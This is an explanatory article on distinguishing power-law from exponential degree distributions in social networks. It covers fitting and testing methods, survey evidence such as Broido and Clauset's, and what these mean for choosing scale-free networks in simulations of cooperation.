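# Power-Law and Exponential Degree Distributions in Social Networks, and Whether Scale-Free Models Are Fair Stand-Ins in Simulations of Cooperation

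## What is a degree distribution, and how do power-law and exponential tails differ?

Researchers often use computer simulations to study how cooperation arises among self-interested individuals. They place agents on a network, let each agent play a simple game with the agents it is linked to, and let successful behaviour spread by imitation. The outcome depends partly on the network. Researchers often choose a scale-free network, in which most agents have few contacts and a handful have very many. The usual reason is that real social networks supposedly have this shape.

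Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues argued in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* (2009) that measurements had shown that numbers of contacts follow a power law, so anyone simulating how real populations cooperate must build "the scale-free nature" of their contacts into the model. Two years earlier, *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) had described such networks as "omnipresent" in natural and man-made systems. Much of this work followed a 2005 result by Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco, who found that scale-free networks sustain cooperation unusually well. The review *Coevolutionary games* (2009) lists later studies that varied the clustering, the agents' memory or the way of counting payoffs.

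Researchers have since used scale-free networks in simulations built on language models. Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave 50 language-model agents different personalities and ran them on several networks, including a scale-free one. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, used a scale-free network of 80 agents and a language model meant to influence their behaviour. Opinion modellers also use scale-free networks. *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) uses one with 3,961 agents on the grounds that its properties "align with those observed in real-world social networks".

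Some papers, such as *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026), claim only that real networks, including social ones, often have uneven numbers of contacts. This is much easier to defend, since a distribution can be very uneven without being a power law. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci objected early on, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, that the scale-free graphs in Santos and Pacheco's simulations "are not faithful representations of most typical social networks". They still used such graphs as a bounding case, closer to social networks than other artificial graphs are.

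### Degrees and how to count them

A network consists of nodes (here people or agents) and links between pairs of them. The degree of a node, written k, is the number of its direct contacts. Every link adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the mean degree is twice the number of links divided by the number of nodes. For example, one of the real networks in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) records grooming among 24 Japanese macaques. It has 103 links, so its mean degree is 206/24, or about 8.6. The best-connected animal has 16 contacts.

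The degree distribution p(k) is the share of nodes that have degree k. Its tail covers the highest degrees, and the debate over scale-free networks is mostly about the tail. Few nodes have such high degrees, so a plain histogram is noisy there. Researchers therefore often plot the cumulative distribution F(k), the share of nodes with degree k or more, which uses every data point and doesn't require choosing a bin width.

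### Four shapes of tail

Four formulas come up often. Each holds from some minimum degree k_min upwards and includes a constant C that makes the shares add up to one. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tabulate all four with their constants in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*.

| Tail | Formula for p(k) | Appearance with both axes logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | C · k^(−γ) | Straight line with slope −γ |
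| Exponential | C · e^(−k/κ) | Curve that bends down ever more steeply |
| Log-normal | (C/k) · exp[−(ln k − μ)² / (2σ²)] | Parabola, nearly straight over a limited range if σ is large |
| Power law with cutoff | C · k^(−γ) · e^(−k/κ) | Straight at first, then bends down at degrees around κ |

The exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast a power law falls. The scale κ (kappa) is the number of added contacts over which an exponential falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. In the log-normal, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the degree, before any restriction to degrees above k_min.

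For a power law, ln p(k) = ln C − γ ln k, so the logarithm of the share falls linearly with the logarithm of the degree, and the plot is straight when both axes are logarithmic. For an exponential, ln p(k) = ln C − k/κ, so the logarithm of the share falls linearly with the degree itself, and the plot is straight on semi-logarithmic axes, where only the vertical axis is logarithmic. The cumulative distributions keep these shapes, but the power law's exponent becomes γ − 1, while the exponential's κ stays the same.

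Suppose γ = 3 and κ = 2. Going from 10 contacts to 20 divides the power-law share by 2³ = 8 and the exponential share by e⁵, about 148. Going from 20 to 40 divides the power-law share by 8 again, but the exponential share by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Doubling the degree divides the power-law share by the same factor whatever the starting degree, which is the literal meaning of "scale-free". Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the power law is the only distribution whose shape stays the same, up to a constant multiplier, when the units change.

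In practice, the other two formulas cause most of the difficulty in identifying a tail's shape. On doubly logarithmic axes, a log-normal has a slope of −1 − (ln k − μ)/σ², which steepens as k grows. With σ = 2, the slope changes by only about 0.6 over a tenfold range of degrees, which is easy to miss in scattered data. Coscia (2021), in *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist*, fits a power law and a log-normal to the same data and gets two nearly indistinguishable curves. *Power-law Distributions in Information Science* (2010) adds composite cases, such as a log-normal at low values that turns into a power law at high ones. A plot that looks straight is therefore weak evidence of a power law, and telling the shapes apart requires statistical tests.

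Authors also differ on how much of the distribution must follow a power law. *Network Science*, an online textbook by the physicist Albert-László Barabási, defines a scale-free network as one whose degree distribution follows a power law. Few measured quantities follow one over their whole range, so most researchers require only a power-law tail above some k_min.

### A worked pair of networks

Two example networks each have N = 10,000 nodes, a minimum degree of 2 and a mean degree of 4, but one has an exponential tail and the other a power-law tail. The power-law network resembles those produced by the Barabási–Albert (BA) model, which cooperation studies usually use to generate scale-free networks. The model adds one node at a time and links it to m existing nodes, favoring those that already have many links. The resulting network has a power-law exponent of 3 and a mean degree of about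 2m. Qiu set m = 2, and Poncela and colleagues also started from BA networks with a mean degree of 4.

For the exponential network, the mean is k_min + κ, so a mean of 4 requires κ = 2. The cumulative distribution is

F(k) = e^(−(k − 2)/2).

A rough estimate of the largest degree is the value that only one node in N should reach, where F(k) = 1/N. Solving this gives the formula in Šubelj's lecture notes on scale-free networks, with κ in place of 1/λ:

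k_max = k_min + κ ln N = 2 + 2 × 9.2 ≈ 20.

The mean of k² is the variance of k plus the square of its mean. An exponential distribution with scale κ has variance κ², so when κ = 2 and the mean is 4, the mean of k² is 4 + 16 = 20.

For the power-law network, the mean is k_min × (γ − 1)/(γ − 2). An exponent of 3 gives 2 × 2/1 = 4, as required. The constant C works out at 8, so p(k) = 8/k³, and

F(k) = (k/2)^(−2).

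Setting F(k) = 1/10,000 gives k/2 = 100, so the largest degree is about 200. The mean of k² is the integral of k² × 8/k³ = 8/k from the smallest degree, 2, to the largest, 200. This equals 8 × ln(200/2) = 8 × 4.6, or about 37.

| | Exponential tail, κ = 2 | Power-law tail, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | 4 | 4 |
| Nodes with 10 or more contacts | about 180 | 400 |
| Nodes with 20 or more contacts | about 1 | 100 |
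| Nodes with 50 or more contacts | none | 16 |
| Largest degree | about 20 | about 200 |
| Mean of k squared | 20 | about 37 |
| Share of all link ends held by the best-connected 1% | about 3% | about 10% |

These figures treat degree as continuous, which keeps the algebra short. With whole-number degrees, a strict power law of exponent 3 starting at 2 would have a mean nearer 3.2. The largest degree is also only an estimate. Newman's exact formula for the average largest value gives about 350 for the power-law case, because an occasional network has one enormous hub, a node whose degree is far above the mean, and this raises the average.

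The mean of k squared matters because it affects how many contacts an agent's contacts have. A node of degree k is at the end of k links, so following a random link leads to a node of degree k with probability k·p(k)/⟨k⟩, where angle brackets denote means. If the degrees of linked nodes are unrelated, the average contact then has ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ contacts of its own. That is 5 in the exponential network and about 9 in the power-law one, even though both have the same mean degree.

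The gap widens as the networks grow. With a million nodes instead of 10,000, the largest degree rises from 20 to about 30 in the exponential network and from 200 to about 2,000 in the power-law network. The mean of k squared stays at 20 in the exponential network but rises to 8 × ln(1,000), about 55, in the power-law network. There it diverges, meaning that it increases without limit as the network grows.

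Which averages diverge depends on the exponent. The mean of k^n, called the nth moment, is finite for a power law only if n is less than γ − 1:

- With γ at or below 2, even the mean degree diverges.
- With γ above 2 and up to 3, the mean degree is finite but the mean of k squared diverges. At exactly 3 it grows only with the logarithm of the largest degree, as in the example, and below 3 it grows faster, as a power of the largest degree.
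- With γ above 3, the mean of k squared is finite too, and only higher moments diverge.

Every moment is finite for the exponential, the log-normal and the power law with an exponential cutoff. Any moment measured in a finite network is also finite. But when the moment of the underlying distribution diverges, the measured value depends heavily on the few largest hubs and on the size of the sample, so it is a poor guide to the value in the next sample.

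*Network Science* illustrates the difference with a map of about 300,000 web pages, although this is not a social network. An exponential tail with a scale of 1 would imply a largest degree of about 14, while a power law with exponent 2.1 would imply about 95,000. The most-linked page actually had 10,721 incoming links, roughly a ninth of the power-law figure but hundreds of times the exponential one.

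The two tails differ much less in small simulations. For Qiu's 50 agents, the same two formulas give a largest degree of about 14 for the power law and about 10 for the exponential. For the 80 agents of de Curtò and de Zarzà, where m = 3, they give about 27 and 16. With either tail, some agents in a population this small are better connected than others, so its results can hardly show that a power law in particular was responsible.

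### Triangles, groups and the company hubs keep

Two networks can share a degree distribution and still differ in how their links are arranged. Newman's *The structure and function of complex networks* defines the three measures of arrangement that matter for cooperation.

The clustering coefficient measures how often two contacts of the same node are also linked to each other. One version, for the whole network, is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples, where a triple is a node and two of its contacts. The other version finds the share of each node's pairs of contacts that are linked, then averages over nodes. In a five-node example of Newman's with one triangle and eight triples, the first version gives 3/8 (0.375) and the second gives 13/30 (about 0.43), so published values are comparable only if they use the same version.

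A community is a group of nodes with many links inside it and few to the rest of the network, such as a school year or a workplace. Degree assortativity is the correlation between the degrees of linked nodes. It is positive if well-connected nodes tend to link to one another and negative if they tend to link to poorly connected ones.

### The game the agents play

The standard game in these simulations is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Qiu used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1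 and S = 0.

Many theoretical studies use a simpler form, the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector does neither. In the general notation, T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Whether cooperation is worthwhile then depends only on the ratio b/c, and theorists often report a critical benefit-to-cost ratio, above which selection favours cooperation on a given network. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026), for instance, computes this ratio for regular, small-world and BA networks with mean degrees of about 4.

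The letter b means different things in different papers. Poncela and colleagues, like many physicists, set R = 1 and P = S = 0 and write b for the temptation T, which they vary upwards from 1. Raising their b increases the payoff to defectors and makes cooperation harder, whereas raising the benefit b in a donation game makes cooperation easier. Their game is also a borderline case of the dilemma, because P equals S, so a cooperator who meets a defector does no worse than a second defector would.

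Agents in these models usually imitate their contacts and seldom reason about the game. In the procedure of Poncela and colleagues, every agent plays once with each of its contacts and adds up the payoffs. It then picks one contact at random and, if that contact earned more, copies its strategy with a probability equal to the difference in earnings divided by T times the larger of the two degrees. For example, if T = 1.5 and an agent with 4 contacts and earnings of 2 picks a contact with 20 contacts and earnings of 10, the chance of copying is (10 − 2)/(20 × 1.5), or about 27%. Other models use a noisier rule. In *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025), the chance of imitation depends exponentially on the payoff difference divided by a noise level, so agents sometimes copy a contact who is doing worse.

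Without a network, when everyone plays with everyone, this kind of imitation eliminates cooperation. If a share x of the population cooperates, a defector in the donation game earns bx per encounter and a cooperator earns bx − c, so defectors always earn more. On a network, agents compare themselves only with their contacts, and their total earnings depend on how many contacts they have. With the payoffs used by Poncela and colleagues, a cooperator half of whose contacts also cooperate earns 2 per round if it has 4 contacts. It earns 10 with 20 contacts, the most that anyone in the exponential network is likely to have, and 100 with 200 contacts, as the largest hub in the power-law network has. If the modeller instead divides each agent's earnings by its number of contacts, all three cooperators earn 0.5.

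## How can a power law be told from an exponential in real data?

The usual first step is to plot the degree distribution with both axes logarithmic and look for a straight line, but Clauset and colleagues showed that a straight line is weak evidence of a power law. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, all with a minimum of 15, and all three cumulative plots looked roughly straight. The exponential had a scale of 8, so the largest of its 100 values should be about 15 + 8 × ln 100, or 52, and that range is too narrow to show much of the curve's bend.

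Fitting a line to the plot doesn't help. In another test, Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with exponent 2.5. Linear regression on the logarithms of the histogram gave an exponent of 1.5, with a stated error of only 0.1. The regression gives a tail point based on one or two observations the same weight as a point based on thousands. A high R², the share of variance that the line accounts for, isn't good evidence of a power law either, because other distributions often produce one too.

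### Choosing the threshold and the exponent

Clauset and colleagues proposed a procedure that doesn't use the plot, and most of the later disagreement is about how far to trust it. The first step is to choose k_min, the degree at which the tail begins. Setting it too low includes nodes that don't follow the power law in the fit, while setting it too high excludes good data.

The researcher tries each possible threshold in turn, fits an exponent to the nodes at or above it, and measures how far the data lie from the fit. The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions:

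D = max |S(k) − F(k)|, for k ≥ k_min.

Here S(k) is the share of tail nodes with degree k or more, and F(k) is the share the fitted power law predicts. The fit uses the threshold with the smallest D.

The exponent at each threshold comes from maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed degrees most probable. For whole-number degrees the exact answer requires a numerical search, but a good approximation is

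γ = 1 + n / Σ ln[k_i / (k_min − ½)],

where n is the number of nodes in the tail and the sum runs over their degrees k_i. The more the degrees spread out above the threshold, the larger the sum and the smaller the exponent. The ½ comes from treating each degree as a continuous value rounded to the nearest whole number. The approximation is accurate to about 1% if k_min is at least 6, and the standard error is roughly (γ − 1)/√n.

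### Testing whether a power law is plausible

A computer can fit a power law to any data, so the fit has to be tested. Clauset and colleagues do this by generating thousands of synthetic data sets. Values above the threshold follow the fitted power law, and values below it are drawn at random from the real values below it. The p-value is the share of synthetic sets that lie further from their own best-fitting power law than the real data lie from theirs.

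Each synthetic set must go through the same fitting procedure as the real data, including the choice of threshold. That procedure picks the threshold and exponent that best fit the real data, so the real fit would look too good if the synthetic sets were not fitted the same way. About 2,500 synthetic sets are enough to get the p-value right to two decimal places.

Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value therefore means the data are consistent with a power law, whereas in most experiments researchers hope for a low one. But a high p-value is weak support when data are scarce, because with 100 observations or fewer, the average p-value was also above 0.1 for their exponential and log-normal samples.

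### Comparing a power law with an exponential

The last step is to fit a rival distribution to the same tail and see which of the two makes the data more probable. The log-likelihood ratio is

R = Σ [ln p₁(k_i) − ln p₂(k_i)],

where p₁ is the fitted power law and p₂ the fitted rival. A positive R favors the power law and a negative R favors the rival, but a small R of either sign could be due to chance. A test devised by Quang Vuong judges this from the spread of the individual differences. If σ is their standard deviation, then z = R/(σ√n) behaves approximately like a standard normal variable when the two distributions fit equally well. Clauset and colleagues trust the sign of R only if the resulting p-value is below 0.1.

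Suppose a network has ten nodes in its tail, with degrees 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 26 and 60, and k_min is 10. The rounding approximation puts the lower edge of the tail at 9.5.

- For the power law, the logarithms of k/9.5 add up to 5.43, so γ = 1 + 10/5.43 = 2.84, with a standard error of 0.58.
- For the exponential, the best-fitting scale is the mean distance above the edge. The mean degree is 19.4, so κ = 19.4 − 9.5 = 9.9.

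The log-likelihood is n ln[(γ − 1)/9.5] − γ × 5.43 for the power law and −n ln κ − n for the exponential. These come to −31.835 and −32.925, so R = 1.09. The data are about three times as probable under the power law (e^1.09 ≈ 3). Node by node, the differences are:

| Degree | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 26 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln p₁ − ln p₂ | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.52 |

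The power law fits better just above the threshold and at the hub, while the exponential fits better in between. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.39, so z = 1.09/(0.39 × √10) ≈ 0.89 and p is about 0.38, which makes the comparison inconclusive. The goodness-of-fit test would not rule out either shape, since the KS distances are 0.07 for the power law and 0.17 for the exponential, and with ten nodes gaps of this size are common by chance.

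The sign of R also depends on a single node. If the hub had 40 contacts instead of 60, R would be 0.02, which is almost a tie. Removing the hub and refitting both distributions gives R = −0.41, in favor of the exponential. More data would be enough to distinguish the two distributions, since 100 nodes with degrees in the same proportions would give R = 10.9 and a p-value of about 0.005.

The test has to be modified when one distribution is a special case of the other. For example, the pure power law is a special case of the power law with an exponential cutoff. The version with a cutoff always fits at least as well, so R is never positive. Researchers then check whether the improvement in fit is larger than an unnecessary extra parameter would produce by chance.

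### Plausible is not the same as best

The goodness-of-fit test checks whether a power law is plausible, while the likelihood comparison checks whether it fits better than another distribution, so a power law can pass either one and fail the other. Clauset and colleagues applied both to 24 data sets. The closest to a social network was a set of email address books belonging to 4,581 computer users at a university. The power law was plausible for this data set (p = 0.16) and fit slightly better than the exponential, but not significantly (p = 0.52). The log-normal fit slightly better than the power law, again inconclusively, and a power law with a cutoff fit clearly better than the pure power law.

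The sizes of files that computers at a research laboratory downloaded from the web showed the reverse pattern. The goodness-of-fit test firmly rejected the power law, but the exponential, the log-normal and the stretched exponential fit even worse. Of the 24 data sets, 17 were consistent with a power law, but only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, gave a good fit with no plausible alternative.

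A paper that reports only that a power law "fits" may therefore have shown very little. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019), a survey of hundreds of networks, separates the test of whether a power law is plausible from the comparison with rival distributions. Its "Super-Weak" category requires only that no rival beats the power law, while "Weakest" requires only that the power law is plausible. For someone choosing a network for a simulation of cooperation, the comparison is usually more useful, because an exponential network is a real alternative to a scale-free one. If the comparison is inconclusive, it gives no reason to prefer either.

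### Small tails and dependent degrees

Even a large network may have few nodes in its tail. The power law fitted to the address books began at 57 contacts (±21) and covered 196 of the 4,581 users, about 4%. Broido and Clauset require only 50 nodes in the tail for their "Weak" category.

In small networks, the test can also make the opposite error and reject a true power law. van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, grew networks with a true exponent of 2.1 by preferential attachment, the principle behind the BA model. Below about 10,000 nodes, the procedure usually estimated the exponent badly and then wrongly rejected the power law.

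Part of the trouble is that the procedure tests for an exact power law above the threshold. Van der Hoorn and colleagues point out that even the simplest preferential-attachment model doesn't produce one. With one link per new node, its degree distribution is

p(k) = 4 / [k(k + 1)(k + 2)].

This approaches 4/k³ at high degrees, but it is 24% lower at k = 10 and still 6% lower at k = 50. With enough data, a strict test should detect the difference. Van der Hoorn and colleagues therefore favor a looser definition, regular variation, which only requires the tail to approach a power law. The result also depends on the measure of distance. *Beyond the Power Law* (2023) reanalyzed the networks of Broido and Clauset with other goodness-of-fit tests, which accepted the power law for more degree sequences than the KS test did.

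All of these calculations also assume that each degree is an independent draw. In a network this can't be strictly true, because every link raises the degrees of two nodes. A low p-value may therefore mean that the degrees depend on one another rather than that the power law is wrong. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) makes this point about power-law tests in general. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (2019) showed that correlated data cause wrong rejections and overly narrow error bars, and that the problem also affects comparisons between distributions. Vuong's test treats the individual differences as independent, so its p-values can also be wrong. *Dependence-Robust Inference Using Resampled Statistics* (2020) adapts the likelihood comparison to dependent data.

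### Ties at the threshold

The procedure uses the same data to choose the threshold, estimate the exponent and judge the result. Broido and Clauset acknowledge that this favors the power law in one respect, because the alternatives are compared with it only on the part of the tail that suits the power law best. Reusing the data also means that the standard error understates the uncertainty in the exponent.

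*Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) studies a common variant that treats degrees as continuous. The variant ranks the nodes from the highest degree down and chooses how many to keep. Because degrees are whole numbers, several nodes often share the threshold degree, and the variant can keep some of these tied nodes and drop others.

This variant calculates the exponent by dividing the number of nodes included in the fit by the sum of the logarithms of their degrees relative to the threshold, then adding 1. A node at the threshold adds 1 to the count but ln 1 = 0 to the sum, so each tied node included in the fit raises the exponent. Suppose 100 nodes have more than 20 contacts, the logarithms of their degrees relative to 20 add up to 52, and ten more nodes have exactly 20 contacts. If none of the ten are included, the exponent is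 1 + 100/52 = 2.92. If nine are included and the tenth is used as the threshold, the exponent is 1 + 109/52 = 3.10.

These two values lie on opposite sides of 3, where the variance of the degrees changes from infinite to finite in an unlimited network. Wang applied the variant to 3,440 degree sequences from the collection that Broido and Clauset had used. The estimates at the two ends of the selected tie fell on opposite sides of 3 in 9.9% of all fits and in 18.7% of those for the 470 social sequences. For these networks, whether the mean of k squared should keep growing with population size or level off depends on an arbitrary choice among nodes of equal degree. A modeler scaling up a simulation would get a different hub structure from each estimate.

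The whole-number procedure described above keeps or drops tied values together, so it doesn't have this problem. But it kept a median of 3.7 times as many nodes as the continuous variant, and the two disagreed about the boundary in 10.6% of the sequences. The range of thresholds searched can matter even more than the choice of procedure. For a network of 9,875 coauthors in theoretical high-energy physics, an unrestricted search kept 58 people and gave an exponent of about 7. A search limited to between 162 and 646 people kept 579 and gave an exponent of about 4.

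Wang also checked the usual 95% confidence intervals on simulated preferential-attachment networks in which each new node made four links. When the true exponent was 4, the intervals contained it in only 52% of networks with 10,000 nodes and 58% of networks with a million. For exponents of 3 or less, the intervals were too wide and contained the true value more than 98% of the time. A published exponent can therefore be less accurate than its narrow error bar suggests, even in a very large network.

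### How sampling and surveys distort the tail

The tests assume that the recorded degrees are accurate. Clauset and colleagues noted that some of their data sets came from samples known to be biased, but they did not try to correct for the bias. The effect of missing links or people on the tail of the distribution depends on how they went missing.

If a study misses links at random, a power-law tail keeps its exponent, and an exponential tail stays exponential with a smaller scale. Both tails lose high-degree nodes. In the earlier example networks, losing half the links at random cuts the number of nodes with ten or more contacts from 400 to somewhat over 100 in the power-law network, and from about 180 to about 7 in the exponential one. Recording only a random half of the people has the same effect on degrees and also halves the number of nodes. With fewer nodes in the tail, the likelihood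 comparison is more often inconclusive. If the best-connected people lose a larger share of their links, perhaps because they forget more of their contacts, the tail bends downward and a true power law can seem to have a cutoff.

Finding people by following links has the opposite bias. A random link leads to a person with probability proportional to their degree, so the sample contains too many hubs, and a power law with exponent 3 appears to have exponent 2. An exponential tail still falls off exponentially, but the mean degree is inflated. In the earlier exponential network, it would appear to be 5 instead of 4.

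Questionnaires often limit how many friends a respondent may name. If the limit is ten and researchers count the names each person gives, everyone with more than ten friends is recorded as having ten, so the data contain no information about the tail above ten. Counting the names each person receives avoids this cutoff, but it still undercounts popular people, because some of their friends reach the limit before naming them. Someone with 60 friends, each of whom has 20 friends and names ten of them at random, would be named about 30 times.

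A limit can even reverse the likelihood comparison. If the ten degrees in the worked example came from a survey with a limit of 25, the two highest, 26 and 60, would both appear as 25. This removes the hub that had put the power law ahead, so refitting the two distributions changes R from 1.09 to −0.67. The exponential is now ahead, though still not significantly.

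## What do surveys of many networks find about social networks?

Some social networks look like power laws and others don't, so several teams have each applied one procedure to a large collection of networks. Three of these surveys appeared in 2018 and 2019. Broido and Clauset concluded that scale-free networks are rare, and the other two teams replied that they are not. Much of the conflict arises because the teams defined "scale-free" differently. They disagree far less about social networks than about networks in general.

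### Grades of evidence in 928 data sets

Broido and Clauset drew 928 data sets from the Index of Complex Networks, an online catalog covering all fields of science. Many of these have more than one degree distribution. In a directed network, for example, researchers can count each node's incoming links, its outgoing links or both. Broido and Clauset therefore converted each data set into one or more simple networks and discarded any simple network with a mean degree below 2 or above the square root of its number of nodes. They applied the fitting procedure from the previous section to the remaining 3,662 simple networks and graded each data set by how many of its simple networks passed.

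| Grade | Requirement | All data sets | Without fungi | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% | 29% | 50% |
| Super-Weak | No rival beats the power law in at least half of the simple networks | 46% | 65% | 41% |
| Weakest | The power law is plausible in at least half | 29% | 40% | 48% |
| Weak | Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 19% | 27% | 31% |
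| Strong | Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 in at least half | 10% | 13% | 0% |
| Strongest | Strong, with nearly all of the simple networks passing | 4% | 5% | 0% |

The grades overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%. One column excludes fungi because maps of fungal and slime mold growth make up 28% of the data sets, and all of them are Not Scale Free. Across all the data sets, 49% are Not Scale Free, close to the 50% for social networks. Without the fungi, the overall figure drops to 29%, so social networks lack any evidence of a power law unusually often.

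The percentages also show why no social network is Strong. Half of the social data sets are Super-Weak, Weakest or both. Since 41% are Super-Weak and 48% are Weakest, about 39% must be both, and only 9% are Weakest without being Super-Weak. At least 22% are therefore both Weak and Super-Weak, and only their exponents can have kept them from being Strong. Those exponents are probably above 3, because most of the exponents below 2 in the collection belong to the fungal networks. Broido and Clauset therefore found social networks with a plausible power-law tail, but none whose exponent implies the extreme hubs that scale-free networks are known for. The BA model's theoretical exponent is exactly 3, which is on the edge of the Strong range.

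Across all domains, the exponential fit better than the power law in 41% of data sets and worse in 33%, with the rest inconclusive. These figures aren't evidence about social networks, because the data sets include fungal networks. The share of other data sets in which the exponential fit better could be anywhere from 18%, if it fit better in every fungal network, to 57%, if it did so in none. The log-normal fit better than the power law in 48% of all data sets and worse in 12%.

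The percentages for social networks have their own weakness because many of the data sets are near-copies of one another. The same catalog holds more than 100 networks of Norwegian company boards and more than 50 Facebook networks from individual colleges. The Facebook networks in the survey are Not Scale Free, and roughly half of the Norwegian ones are Weak. A different mix of these two families would have noticeably changed the percentages.

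### Barabási's objections

The preprint of the survey caused a long argument online in January 2018 (Holme, 2019, *Rare and everywhere*). Barabási, who had introduced the BA model with Réka Albert in 1999, replied in a blog post that March.

Barabási objected mainly that Broido and Clauset had fitted the wrong curve. In his account, a pure power law appears only in idealized models. When existing members of a network also link to one another, the distribution flattens at low degrees and becomes C(k + A)^(−γ), where A is a constant. When nodes leave, or when new nodes favor hubs less than in proportion to their degree, the tail gets a cutoff. He argued that a feather's slow fall is a reason to add air resistance to the theory of gravity, not to reject the theory. A power law with a cutoff was favored over a pure one in more than half of the data sets, which he took as confirmation.

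The flattening at low degrees has a limited effect on the fits because the fitting procedure discards low degrees. With A = 5, the slope at 50 contacts is already 91% of its final value. Cutoffs matter more, but Broido and Clauset's results stayed similar when they removed the power law with a cutoff from the list of rivals. A better fit for the cutoff version also doesn't confirm the theory. Its formula becomes a plain exponential when γ is zero, so it also fits exponential networks better than a pure power law does. If Barabási is right that real networks have cutoffs, a plain BA network gives simulated populations hubs that are too large.

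He also objected to counting all the simple networks derived from one data set equally. In a citation network, the number of citations a paper receives may follow a power law, but the number of references it makes depends on journal policy. Counting both equally can keep the data set from qualifying as scale-free even if the distribution that matters follows a power law. Broido and Clauset tested this objection by letting a data set qualify if any one of its degree sequences did, and the share in the Strong grade rose from 10% to 18%. The objection matters little for social networks, since more than nine in ten of the social data sets were simple networks from the start. Each of those produced at most two degree sequences, one for the whole network and one for its largest connected part.

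Barabási's most damaging point was about the control tests. Broido and Clauset had simulated 100 preferential-attachment networks and 100 random graphs, each with 5,000 nodes. In a random graph, every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. The preprint's results for these simulated networks appear below, next to the published figures for social networks.

| | Super-Weak | Weakest | Weak | Strong |
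|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated preferential attachment | 87% | 62% | 62% | 60% |
| Simulated random graphs | 16% | 51% | 50% | 0% |
| Social data sets | 41% | 48% | 31% | 0% |

No preferential-attachment network reached the Strongest grade, although the model is the textbook example of a scale-free network. Broido and Clauset explained that every new node in their version made exactly three outgoing links, so the distribution of outgoing links could never be a power law. They had no similar explanation for why half of the random graphs were graded Weak despite having no hubs. Barabási is right that this makes the lower grades unreliable. But it also counts against his own view of social networks, which reach the Weakest and Weak grades no more often than random graphs do. The Super-Weak grade separates preferential-attachment networks from random graphs much better, and social networks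 fall between the two.

Barabási argued that the exact shape of the degree distribution matters less than its variance, and that a network whose degrees vary much more than those of a random graph of the same size will behave like a scale-free one even without a pure power law. His proposed check is too easy to pass. An exponential distribution with a minimum degree of 1 and a mean of 10 has a standard deviation of 9, while a random graph with the same mean has one of about 3.2. The exponential network therefore passes, although its tail is as thin as any discussed here.

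Broido and Clauset accept that a scale-free model can serve for some calculations, such as epidemic thresholds, when real degrees are merely heavy-tailed (the tail falls more slowly than an exponential). They are more skeptical of results that need the variance in degree to keep growing with network size. In their data, networks of 100 to 1,000 nodes often had more uneven degrees, relative to the mean, than networks several orders of magnitude larger.

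### Power laws that hold only in the limit

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, answered the survey with the looser definition mentioned in the previous section, regular variation. They count a distribution as a power law if its cumulative distribution has the form

F(k) = ℓ(k) · k^(−(γ − 1)),

where ℓ(k) is a slowly varying function. For any fixed multiplier t, the ratio ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) must approach 1 as k grows. The logarithm is an example. Doubling k from 10 to 20 raises ln k by 30%, but doubling it from one million to two million raises it by only 5%. The distribution can therefore have any shape at low degrees as long as it settles into a power law eventually. Preferential-attachment networks qualify, while exponentials, log-normals and power laws with a fixed cutoff don't.

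To classify a network, Voitalov and colleagues estimate a number called the extreme value index, ξ (xi), which describes how the largest value in a sample behaves as the sample grows. For a regularly varying distribution, ξ = 1/(γ − 1). They use three estimators (Hill, Moments and Kernel), each of which mathematicians have proved to converge on the right value for independent draws from any such distribution. The classes are:

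- "not power-law", if at least one estimate is zero or negative
- "hardly power-law", if all three are positive but at least one is 1/4 or less
- "power-law", if all three are above 1/4, which means an exponent below 5

Within the last class, they identify networks for which all three estimates exceed 1/2. These networks have exponents below 3, so the variance of their degrees diverges.

Voitalov and colleagues call the threshold of 1/4 completely arbitrary. They chose it because it corresponds to an exponent of 5, the largest they knew to make a difference in any model, in this case a model of magnetism. The limit is generous for simulations of cooperation, because a network can count as a power law and still have hubs much closer in size to those of an exponential network than to those of a BA-like one. For example, a network of 10,000 nodes with an exponent of 5 and a mean degree of 4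 has a minimum degree of 3 and a largest degree of about 3 × 10,000^(1/4), or 30. In the earlier worked examples, the largest degree was about 20 in the exponential network and about 200 in the BA-like network.

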